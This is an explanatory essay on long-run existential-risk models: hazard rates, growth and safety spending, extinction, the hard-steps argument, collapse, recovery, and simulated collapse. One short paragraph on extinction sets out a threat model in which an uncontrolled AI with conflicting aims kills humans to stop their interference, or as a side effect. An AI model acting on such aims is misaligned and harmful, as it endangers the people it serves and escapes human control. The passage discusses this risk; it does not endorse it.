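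The median answer ranged from about 1% to about 49%. A constant hazard of 0.1% per century would produce the lower figure, and one of about 6.5% per century would produce the higher. The differences between the models were larger than the uncertainty within any of them and came almost entirely from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single long-range figure is best read as a statement about the modeller's assumptions.

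A few more centuries of survival would be only weak evidence that civilization can last forever. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that evidence barely changes prior beliefs when two theories predict nearly the same observations. A theory with a constant hazard of 0.1% per century gives a 99.9% chance of surviving the next century, and a theory with no hazard gives 100%. Ten centuries of survival would shift the odds between them by only about 1%, although only the second theory allows civilization to last forever.

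### Growth as a way to a finite sum

If observation cannot show how the hazard rate changes over time, one can instead look for a mechanism that would make it fall. A civilization might found settlements faster than they fail, making the loss of all of them at once ever less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) proposes another mechanism, in which richer societies choose to buy more safety.

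They begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any danger, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Losing technology doesn't prevent this either. They argue that if a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would largely have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the following century again, and enough repetitions would end in catastrophe. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, but it helps only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total hazard to be finite. Nothing in this first model implies that it will.

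Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. New technology makes people richer but also directly raises the hazard. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, and the planner accepts the danger. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

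Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is just too slow. The hazard eventually falls exponentially, giving a finite total, only if γ is above 1. In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year and the present hazard is 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and in the long run it halves roughly every 170 years. The chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe is about 65%, though the model excludes natural disasters. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

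The model also requires that safety spending can keep ahead of new dangers, so that the hazard falls if a society holds its consumption fixed and spends all further gains on safety. Otherwise, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization. In an earlier version of the argument, written alone, Aschenbrenner likewise warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

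In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that the earlier paper treats policy as a single decision by the whole world, weighing consumption against danger. Real governments compete, and each may leave the cost of safety to the others. The objection also applies to the newer model, which has a single planner. Growing wealth would make people willing to pay for safety but would not ensure that they could agree to do so.

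The effect of growth on risk also depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than from having them, a society that stops inventing may be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth then has an ambiguous effect on risk. The later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) argues that stagnation is perfectly safe only if no risky technology already exists. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

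The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall far enough. The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which risk will be low for good. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the hazard is 20% in every century, a civilization survives four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If it is 1%, the average rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because the later hazards remain. Surviving this century secures an enormous future only if those hazards are very low.

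Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes a related criticism of calculations that use cumulative risk over a very long time instead of the risk in each period. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a civilization needs an average hazard of about one in 14 million per century. An action taken in one century can achieve that only if it affects millions of others. Thorstad had criticized an earlier draft of the growth model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new one withstands his criticism. Unlike many believers in a time of perils, they now offer a reason for the hazard to fall, but it depends on safety being affordable and on somebody being able to buy it for everyone.

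### What a memoryless model leaves out

In the worked example, a society has the same prospects whether it collapsed ten or a thousand years ago. But a recently collapsed society may still have working machines and people who can repair them, while one that collapsed long ago may have cleaner soil and no living memory of the war. The usual remedy is to divide a state into several, such as "recently collapsed" and "long collapsed", or to let the chances of moving between states depend on a changing quantity, such as the remaining resources tracked in simulations of collapse. Each addition requires more estimates, and there are no past collapses of a global civilization to base them on.

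Smaller societies provide some evidence. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, treats past agrarian civilizations as a single group and finds that they have Type II survivorship, which in population biology means that the chance of dying is roughly the same at every age. This fits a memoryless model, but it may also result from mixing civilizations that were not equally sturdy from the start. Even if each became more fragile with age, the weaker ones would collapse first and leave a sturdier group behind, and the two effects could cancel out and keep the average hazard flat. These civilizations also had neighbours and successors, so their endings are poor evidence about a worldwide collapse with nobody outside it to carry on.

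A chain with fixed transition probabilities also leaves out foresight. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the prospect of faster growth lowers the hazard today because people take more care when they have more to lose. Likewise, a regime that expects a revolt can act before it starts, and the regime's opponents can prepare for its ruler's death. The probability of leaving a state therefore depends partly on what people in that state believe the probability is.

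## Extinction

The word "extinction" covers at least four different events, only some of which rule out the return of a technological civilization. *Homo sapiens* could turn into something else, or it could die out and leave no successor. A larger disaster could end all intelligent life on Earth, and a still larger one could end all life that began on Earth.

### Four senses of extinction

Transformed descendants could carry on human civilization, but Bostrom adds that they could themselves die out later, so a transformation may only postpone a complete end. The loss of *Homo sapiens* through such a transformation may not be final either, since descendants who had stored human genomes might be able to recreate the species.

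When humanity dies out with no successor, nobody is left to rebuild civilization, so extinction is an absorbing state for human civilization, with one exception. Some people have suggested storing human DNA and records on the Moon so that a later civilization could find them and bring humans back. This would work only if such a civilization arose.

The end of all intelligent life on Earth is harder to define. If "intelligent" means able to build advanced technology, it is currently the same as human extinction, because no other species qualifies. If apes, crows and octopuses also count, it would take a much bigger disaster. In either case, surviving animals might evolve intelligence again, so the state is not absorbing while the Earth can still support complex life.

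The extinction of all Earth-originating life comes closest to being permanent for the planet. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) points out that no mass extinction since the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, has wiped out all life. Life could in principle start again on a sterile Earth, but it would have perhaps a billion years to develop as far as life has in the past four billion or so.

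### Could intelligence evolve again?

A new intelligent species would matter to anyone who cares whether the Earth has any civilization, human or not, though it would not undo human extinction.

One estimate puts the chance that no technological species would evolve after a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about 0.05%. After that disaster, a technological species evolved within 66 million years. The estimate doubles this figure to allow for an even chance that no such species would have appeared in that time, which gives an average wait of 132 million years. If the chance of one evolving is the same every year and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance of no recovery is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

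The same method gives a far more extreme result if chimpanzees survive. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 5.5 million years ago, and with an average wait of that length, the chance of no recovery is about 1 in 10^79. No claim about evolution warrants that much confidence, and the person who did the calculation adds that uncertainty about the model makes the true chance higher. The result depends almost entirely on the average wait, which comes from a single case.

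That case is also a biased sample, because people can ask the question only on a planet where intelligence evolved. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the early appearance of life, which it calls "a selection effect, not a rate measurement". If some steps towards observers usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, observers will exist only where those steps happened unusually early. The chance of no recovery would be about 90% if the true average wait were 10 billion years.

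The habitable period may also be shorter than a billion years for large animals, since the climate would become harsh long before the oceans evaporated. With 500 million years left, the original calculation gives a 2% chance of no recovery, and with 100 million it gives 47%. However, *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that complex life could last considerably longer than earlier studies suggested.

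Human intelligence may have been an accident. Some theories attribute it to sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because mates prefer it, and such a preference might never arise again. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) notes that neither dinosaurs nor early mammals produced a technological species in about 150 million years. But it also says that a replacement for humans within a few million years is easy to imagine, and reports the astronomer Frank Drake's suggestion that raccoons might be next. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) also treats a successor as plausible, because intelligence, tool use, communication and social behaviour are all common among animals. However, the 150 million years without a technological species suggest that these traits are not enough to produce a civilization.

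A later species might never develop industry, even if it were very intelligent, because humans have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil and scattered phosphorus and metals once concentrated in rich deposits. Geological processes would replace some of the coal and oil over tens of millions of years, but not uranium.

### The hard-steps argument

The best-known reason to expect no second intelligence comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he noticed that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life. Evolution and the aging of a star have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if they ran on the same timescale. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the time available, and that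 it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

He explained this by "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. On the rare planets where all of them happen, the last one therefore comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one hard step and four-fifths of the way for four. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

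If a disaster killed only humans, the first four achievements would still be in place. If the last step was hard, the remaining billion years would probably not be enough for a second intelligence to evolve. If only the earlier steps were hard, other primates could plausibly follow the same path. A disaster that spared only bacteria would make a second intelligence much less likely. By Bostrom's dates, complex cells took 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and multicellular organisms took another 1.4 billion.

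Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. A step may look unique because the other lineages that took it died out and left no trace, or because the first lineage to take it stopped the rest. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals and other relatives, in which case human extinction would remove the obstacle. Low oxygen may also explain why humans took so long to appear. People need at least half of today's level of oxygen to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history.

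Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* goes too far in concluding from this that other intelligent life could readily emerge if humans went extinct. Mills and colleagues offer an alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have refuted it. Oxygen levels have also been suitable for some 400 million years, yet only one technological species is known to have appeared in that time.

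The economist Robin Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the new model leaves too much unexplained. The major changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time life has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, which otherwise looks like a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks the universe looks empty, so something must make visible, expanding civilizations extremely rare. If the steps up to the present were easy, the obstacle must lie ahead, and a second intelligent species on Earth would face it too.

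The 0.05% figure is far too confident, but so would be a claim that intelligence could never return. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 93 people had put the chance at 40% as of October 2025 in *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022). The question is due to be settled in the year 3001, which is far too early for another civilization to have evolved, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity did go extinct.

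### How a species of billions could die out

A disaster causes extinction only if it kills everyone or leaves too few people to sustain a population. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, more than lived in the Roman Empire. That many survivors could still die out later. Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100.

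Direct killing means war, disease or deliberate attack. A natural pandemic is unlikely to cause human extinction, because it would have to kill almost everyone it infected and reach every isolated group. Someone designing a pathogen could try to combine long incubation, easy spread and high lethality, and could release several pathogens at once. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in known life. They feared that such bacteria would evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

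Other disasters would destroy the conditions people need to live. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people this way, while another expects much less soot and a milder effect. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could also darken the sky, and extreme warming could make most of the planet too hot for humans. These disasters tend to leave refuges, such as coasts with fish or places with large stores of food, so extinction would probably take several of them together.

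A species can also die out because too few children are born, even if deaths do not rise. A disease that made nearly everyone infertile would have this effect. There is little evidence that hormone-disrupting chemicals, which worry some researchers, threaten the species. A slow decline would give people generations to respond, and any group that kept having children would eventually make up most of the population.

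Losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. A system much more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs, might kill them because they could interfere with it. It might also kill them as a side effect of transforming the environment for its own purposes. Such machines might outlive humanity and could prevent another intelligent species from taking control of the planet.

### The natural extinction rate

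Humanity's long survival is evidence that the natural extinction rate is low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of that survival to estimate an upper limit for all natural causes combined, including unidentified ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the paper assumes a constant extinction rate over that time. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, which makes that a likely upper limit but not a certain one. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

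These are upper bounds, and the real rate could be far lower. Even 1 in 14,000 per year is about 0.7% per century.

This estimate could be biased, because a species that had died out could not make it. Natural hazards may be severe and humans may have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by supposing that a species has to pass some further milestone, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. In their model, the bias moves the near-certain ceiling on the extinction rate only from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 12,000, however rare the milestone is. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and the milestone is a chance event that takes a million years on average. Only about one such species in a thousand would reach it, typically within about 1,000 years, because slower ones would already have died out. The species that reached it would therefore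 usually have a much shorter history than humanity's 200,000 years.

The bias becomes serious if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Any species able to estimate its extinction risk would then have survived that long, however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an annual extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in 100 million, and anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept that some humans might have developed science early. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as much as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development was not fixed.

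Other evidence is consistent with these upper limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest estimate of the extinction rate for a typical mammal species is about 1.8 per million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years. Volcanoes fit less easily, since eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years. But communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, so most eruptions of this size are probably survivable.

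The method cannot set an upper limit on man-made risks, because it works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined, and people have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. At those odds, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times the near-certain ceiling. Human activity can also make natural hazards worse, for example if a government mistook an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

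### Estimates of the total risk

Researchers have to rely on models and judgement to assess man-made dangers. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) models a civilization in which E people have the means to end it, each with a probability P of doing so in any year. The median survival time is then about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos's stand-in for E is the number of people who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques over eight years, roughly 180,000. If each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of triggering a catastrophe, the median survival time would be about 390 years, falling to about 39 years if the chance were 1 in 10 million.

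Small individual risks add up quickly in this model, but E is little more than a guess because it counts people who might be able to use a weapon that does not yet exist. The model also assumes that the weapon never fails. Sotos models the end of a civilization's ability to communicate with other stars. He says the model could be applied to extinction instead, but far fewer people would be able to cause it.

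Published estimates of extinction risk vary enormously. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first. Bostrom warns that people who think the risk is high may be more likely to write books about it. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes produced an overall estimate of a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. For nuclear war alone, one recent calculation puts the chance of extinction at about six in a trillion per year. Ord's estimate of 0.1% over a century is more than a million times higher per year, although it also covers permanent disasters short of extinction.

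Estimates of AI risk often combine outcomes in the same way. In a survey published in 2024, researchers asked 2,778 authors of AI papers about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put it at 10% or more. The answers do not show how much of that probability respondents assigned to extinction itself.

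The Metaculus figures from October 2025 cover only extinction and assume that an AI catastrophe wipes out humanity before 2300. Under that assumption, 71 forecasters gave a median date of February 2046 for the death of the last human, with a range from 2033 to 2086. The figures do not measure how likely such a catastrophe is, and someone who thought it almost impossible could give the same date.

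## Collapse and recovery

People survive a collapse, so whether it is permanent depends on what they can do afterward. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of how states and empires end, uses "societal collapse" to mean the fairly rapid and lasting breakdown of a society's government, economy and population together. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether humanity would survive a collapse, defines it as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and effective government at the same time for more than six months. A collapse by her definition could be over within a year.

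Bostrom distinguishes collapses by what follows them. In a local collapse, one society fails and others carry on, as has happened in every historical case. In a global collapse, no advanced society is left to take over. The survivors may then rebuild without collapsing again, rebuild and collapse again indefinitely (recurrent collapse), or never rebuild (unrecoverable collapse). Only these last two kinds of collapse could be permanent.

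### What past collapses can show

Kemp contrasts Cahokia with Rome. Cahokia, on the Mississippi, had 10,000 to 15,000 people about a thousand years ago. Its population halved within fifty years of the first signs of trouble, and a little over a century later people had abandoned the city and a large region around it. Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but people never left it entirely, and the eastern half of its empire lasted another thousand years. The video channel A Happier World adds that Rome's population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

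By Kemp's count, states have lasted 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres have lasted only 155. Most ended without a societal collapse. Some collapses left ordinary people better off. In the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30% and infant mortality by 24%. When Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up, nobles wrote of ruin and famine, but commoners' tombs became richer. Kemp warns that most written records come from the elites who lost the most. People who move from a city to the countryside leave few traces, so archaeologists often cannot tell whether a city's residents died or left.

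Kemp argues that these cases are relevant today because the modern world is an intensified version of the old one, with more energy use, larger cities and stronger hierarchies. But he expects a modern collapse to be far worse. In a Burlington Gazette interview, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he points out that elites trying to regain control would now have nuclear weapons, and that most people depend on specialized systems and could not easily return to farming. His publisher, Penguin (2025), says a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

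The historical record does not support the idea of recovery after collapse. Cahokia was never rebuilt, although much of the culture it pioneered lived on in other Native American communities for centuries. Past collapses show that languages, skills and customs can outlast the states that spread them, so Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* goes too far in suggesting that they are no guide to the future. But they cannot show whether people would rebuild if no working society were left anywhere. The shocks were also smaller than those of a global collapse. According to A Happier World, no event in history has killed more than 20% of the world's population.

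### Would the survivors die out?

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | fairly unlikely |

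She is optimistic partly because humanity could recover from a small number of survivors. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Even a smaller group would not necessarily die out.

It also rests on what Rodriguez calls the grace period, when survivors could live on stored food, fuel and medicine while learning to farm, fish or hunt. Four billion survivors would use up the supplies within about a year. She expects them to fight over what was left until far fewer people remained, after which the supplies might last a decade or more. For 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest goods would last fifty years in theory, but many would spoil first.

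Learning to live off the land can be hard. In the nineteenth century, more than a hundred well-equipped members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that others would have books. She found that a popular survival handbook contained nearly all the knowledge that several doomed expeditions had lacked.

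Rodriguez's main quantitative argument is that extinction would require many separate groups to all die out. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group does is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%, but she finds it implausible that groups so large would be so likely to die out.

This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that any correlation would make extinction more likely. For example, if there were a 5% chance of a disaster that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She worries most about survivors confined to one small region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought or epidemic might reach them all. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more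 likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She reports spending only an hour or two on several of these questions, so her conclusions are informed guesses.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later, Rodriguez asked whether survivors who had lost both industry and farming would regain them. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last glacial period. Industrialization is harder to judge because it has started only once. If it took about as long as should have been expected, the average wait from the start of farming is roughly 10,000 years. If it had only a 10% chance of happening that soon, the average is about 90,000 years.

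Rodriguez estimates that books, surviving tools and inherited institutions would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on the favourable assumption and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. Institutions, norms and values account for the largest part of the speed-up, a factor of 5 to 10 that she calls very speculative. Without it, her other factors would make recovery between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time.

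She uses these times to estimate the chance that recovery would come before natural extinction. Her headline figure of 97% to 99.99% uses the likely upper limit on the natural extinction rate for the genus *Homo*, 1 in 870,000 per year. With the near-certain upper limit of 1 in 14,000 per year, the pessimistic recovery times give only 32% to 93%. Both calculations assume that survivors would eventually industrialize if they didn't go extinct first. They therefore leave out the main way a collapse could be unrecoverable, the permanent loss of something necessary for industry.

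By the time she published the draft, Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than when she wrote it. Her biggest worry was extreme global warming, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and would take hundreds of thousands of years to fade. She had considered the return of farming the easiest step, but her confidence in it depended on a suitable climate.

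Fuel is the other common worry. Britain industrialized on easily accessible coal, which is now much scarcer. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from scratch, has written that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". Survivors could generate electricity from wind and water, and charcoal can replace coal in making steel, brick and cement, but producing it takes a great deal of woodland. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with present resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

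Some easily mined coal remains. Rodriguez notes that a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. A first attempt at rebuilding might have enough coal if the present civilization leaves such deposits in the ground. Even without coal, a society with thousands of years to spare could industrialize slowly on charcoal and water power, so the loss of coal would more likely delay recovery for a long time than prevent it.

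Survivors might also refuse to rebuild because they blamed technology for the disaster. Rodriguez doubts this could last, since every group would have to refuse, and enforcing a worldwide ban would probably require advanced weapons and surveillance.

Haydn Belfield reviews these questions in a chapter of Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on a post by A Happier World, he summarizes his conclusion that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate a recovered world matter more, because they might be much worse than today's. A civilization could thus recover from a collapse and end up in a different permanent state, such as a stable tyranny.

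### When each attempt has worse odds

A recovered civilization can collapse again. Bostrom argues that this cycle can repeat forever only if something brings down every advanced civilization but never kills everyone. Most explanations of past collapses do not meet that requirement. Bostrom cites the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who argues that societies collapse after adding layers of administration and infrastructure until the burdens outweigh the benefits. But on this account, a society that simplified in time would survive, and over enough cycles some society presumably would simplify in time.

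Resource depletion is a better candidate because it affects every later civilization and need not kill anyone. But it would make each attempt harder than the last instead of keeping civilizations within a steady range.

Three Markov models represent this possibility in increasing detail. All of them measure success by whether a civilization eventually settles other star systems, not by whether it regains its former technology. In the cyclical model, every civilization has the same chances as earlier ones at the same level of technology, so a collapse does harm mainly by allowing more time for extinction to occur. The decay model also counts previous collapses, so the chance of industrializing or reaching other planets can fall with each one.

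The following numbers are invented to show the difference. Suppose the first civilization has a 40% chance of success, and nothing ever drives humanity extinct. If every later civilization also has a 40% chance, one of them is certain to succeed eventually. If the chance instead halves each time, to 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, the probability that none ever succeeds is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × ... ≈ 0.39.

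The species therefore has a 39% chance of failing permanently, even with unlimited time. The chance that at least one of its first four civilizations succeeds is 59%, and all the later ones together add only two percentage points. Such a species depends on its few good attempts, whereas one whose odds stayed constant would eventually succeed if it could keep trying. The speed of the decline matters, as it does with falling hazards. If the odds fell more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 40%, success would still be certain given unlimited time. In practice, a species that kept failing would probably die out.

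In the halving example, one collapse cuts the chance of eventual success from 61% to 35%, even though recovery is guaranteed. By this measure, the collapse does about 43% as much damage as immediate extinction. Someone who asks only whether survivors would rebuild would see no permanent loss.

The two models also imply different precautions. If the odds fall steeply, saving scarce resources for later civilizations matters more than helping survivors recover quickly. A nuclear war that destroyed resources would then be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people but left them intact. If the odds fall slowly and humanity might need hundreds of attempts, small harms that persist through all of them could matter a lot.

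Phosphorus, for example, might limit the number of attempts, because crops need it and farming washes it into the sea. By one rough estimate, reserves would last between 260 and 1,390 years at the present rate of use. If each industrial civilization used them at that rate for 100 to 200 years, there would be enough for between 1 and 14 civilizations. Rodriguez thinks there is enough phosphorus for the next several centuries, but she too doubts that natural resources would last through many collapses.

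The odds need not fall every time, however. Survivors who remembered a catastrophe might handle dangerous technology more carefully, and scrap metal is often easier to use than ore. A gap of 10,000 years would also let forests regrow and much of the excess carbon dioxide leave the air.

The perils-focused model adds detail to the period when a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet settled other planets. It treats each year of technological progress as a separate state, so it can represent even modest setbacks. Suppose the risk of a major collapse is 0.2% a year, and an economic depression delays progress by ten years. The delay adds about two percentage points to the chance of a collapse before the civilization settles other planets. If a collapse reduces the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the civilization's long-run prospects by about 0.4%. These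 numbers are also illustrative, and nobody has good estimates to replace them.

### Simulated collapses

In 2026, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, with Celia Blanco as lead author, simulated repeated collapse in their ten thousand-year scenarios. Each simulated civilization has a level of technology T and a stock of resources R. In every active year,

T(t + 1) = T(t) + r and R(t + 1) = R(t) − δ,

where r is the yearly growth in technology and δ is the yearly depletion of resources. The civilization collapses when its resources run out, or at random with a fixed probability h each year. It then keeps only a fraction of its technology and stays dormant for a set number of years, after which it regains a fixed fraction of its original resources and starts again.

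"Ouroboros", the scenario of repeated collapse, illustrates the rules. Its civilization starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It is dormant for 70 years, restarts with 35% of the original stock, and lasts another 215 years before collapsing again. After another 70 dormant years, it is active for the last 30 years or so. It is therefore active for about 860 of the 1,000 years, or 86%, close to the average of 87% in the full simulations.

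The team ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most of the inputs. Seven scenarios collapsed in every run. The fraction of time a civilization was active ranged from 0.38 in "Living with the Land", a low-impact society with slow recoveries, to 1.00 in "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden". "Big Brother is Watching" collapsed nearly ten times on average and "Deus Ex Machina" about one and a half times. "Transhumanism", in which people merge with their technology, avoided collapse in about two-thirds of runs.

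Haqq-Misra and colleagues took the growth rates from their earlier study and chose the other inputs to fit each scenario's story. They state that their values for the depth of collapse and the speed of recovery do not come from observation. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" cannot collapse because their depletion and hazard are set to zero. The inputs also make collapse inevitable in six of the seven scenarios that always collapsed, because the starting resources last between 240 and about 690 years at the assumed rate of use and so run out before the thousand years are over. The seventh, "Sword of Damocles", has resources that would last 1,600 years, but it has a 0.5% chance of disaster every year.

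The team also varied the inputs one at a time in these seven scenarios. Depletion rate and recovery fraction, the share of the original resources regained after a collapse, had the largest effects in every scenario except "Sword of Damocles", where the hazard rate mattered most. Near certain thresholds, a small change in depletion rate or recovery fraction could greatly increase the time a civilization spent active. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as reducing existential hazards. They also recommend preserving what survivors would need, as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault does with more than a million seed samples, and finding ways to make stored knowledge understandable to people far in the future.

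These are sensible precautions, but the ranking depends on the model's design. Most scenarios have little or no random hazard, which leaves depletion as the main cause of collapse. Technology also has no effect on resources in the model, so a civilization can never use new inventions to relieve a shortage. This is why the fraction of technology that survives a collapse makes almost no difference to the results. Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits this effect and suggest adding it in future work.

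The assumption in "Ouroboros" that matters most for permanence is that every recovery restores the same fraction of the original stock. The model also doesn't allow a collapse to cause extinction. If it ran forever with its standard inputs, the civilization would alternate between about 215 active years and 70 dormant ones, and would be active about 75% of the time. If each recovery instead restored 35% of the stock with which the previous active period began, the active periods would last about 615 years, 215, 75, 26 and so on. They would add up to only about 950 years, even if the cycle never ended.

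## Permanent stagnation

A civilization on a plateau has permanently stopped developing, although physics would allow better technology. Something has to keep its people from developing what remains possible. A civilization that stopped because little was left to invent would be a different case, since it would already have nearly everything technology can provide.

Bostrom conjectures that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. If he is right, a plateau short of that point can last only if research effectively stops. The conjecture would be false if some such capability stayed out of reach despite endless effort, or if people never developed it even though other research continued. People on a plateau might not know it, because a thousand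 years without a major discovery would look much the same whether or not anything remained to discover.

### Bostrom's four explanations

Bostrom considers four reasons why development might level off before it fundamentally changes the human condition. He dismisses one of them, physical impossibility, because the known laws of physics appear to permit forms of life and organization far beyond the present ones.

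The necessary technology might instead be too difficult. A long series of feasible steps would only delay it. The barrier would be permanent only if the technology required systems so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or assemble them from separately tested parts. Bostrom cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that safety mechanisms can backfire by making a system more complicated. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that one of them is a traitor. Bostrom replies that such barriers would have to block every route at once, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. This reply is good if the routes are independent, but weaker if they all rely on the same thing, such as very complex software.

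Societies might stagnate because they reach a limit of complexity. In Tainter's theory, societies collapse when the burdens of administration outgrow its benefits. To cause permanent stagnation, this process would have to end in a standstill instead of a collapse. Bostrom doubts that the technologies still to be developed require a more complex society than today's.

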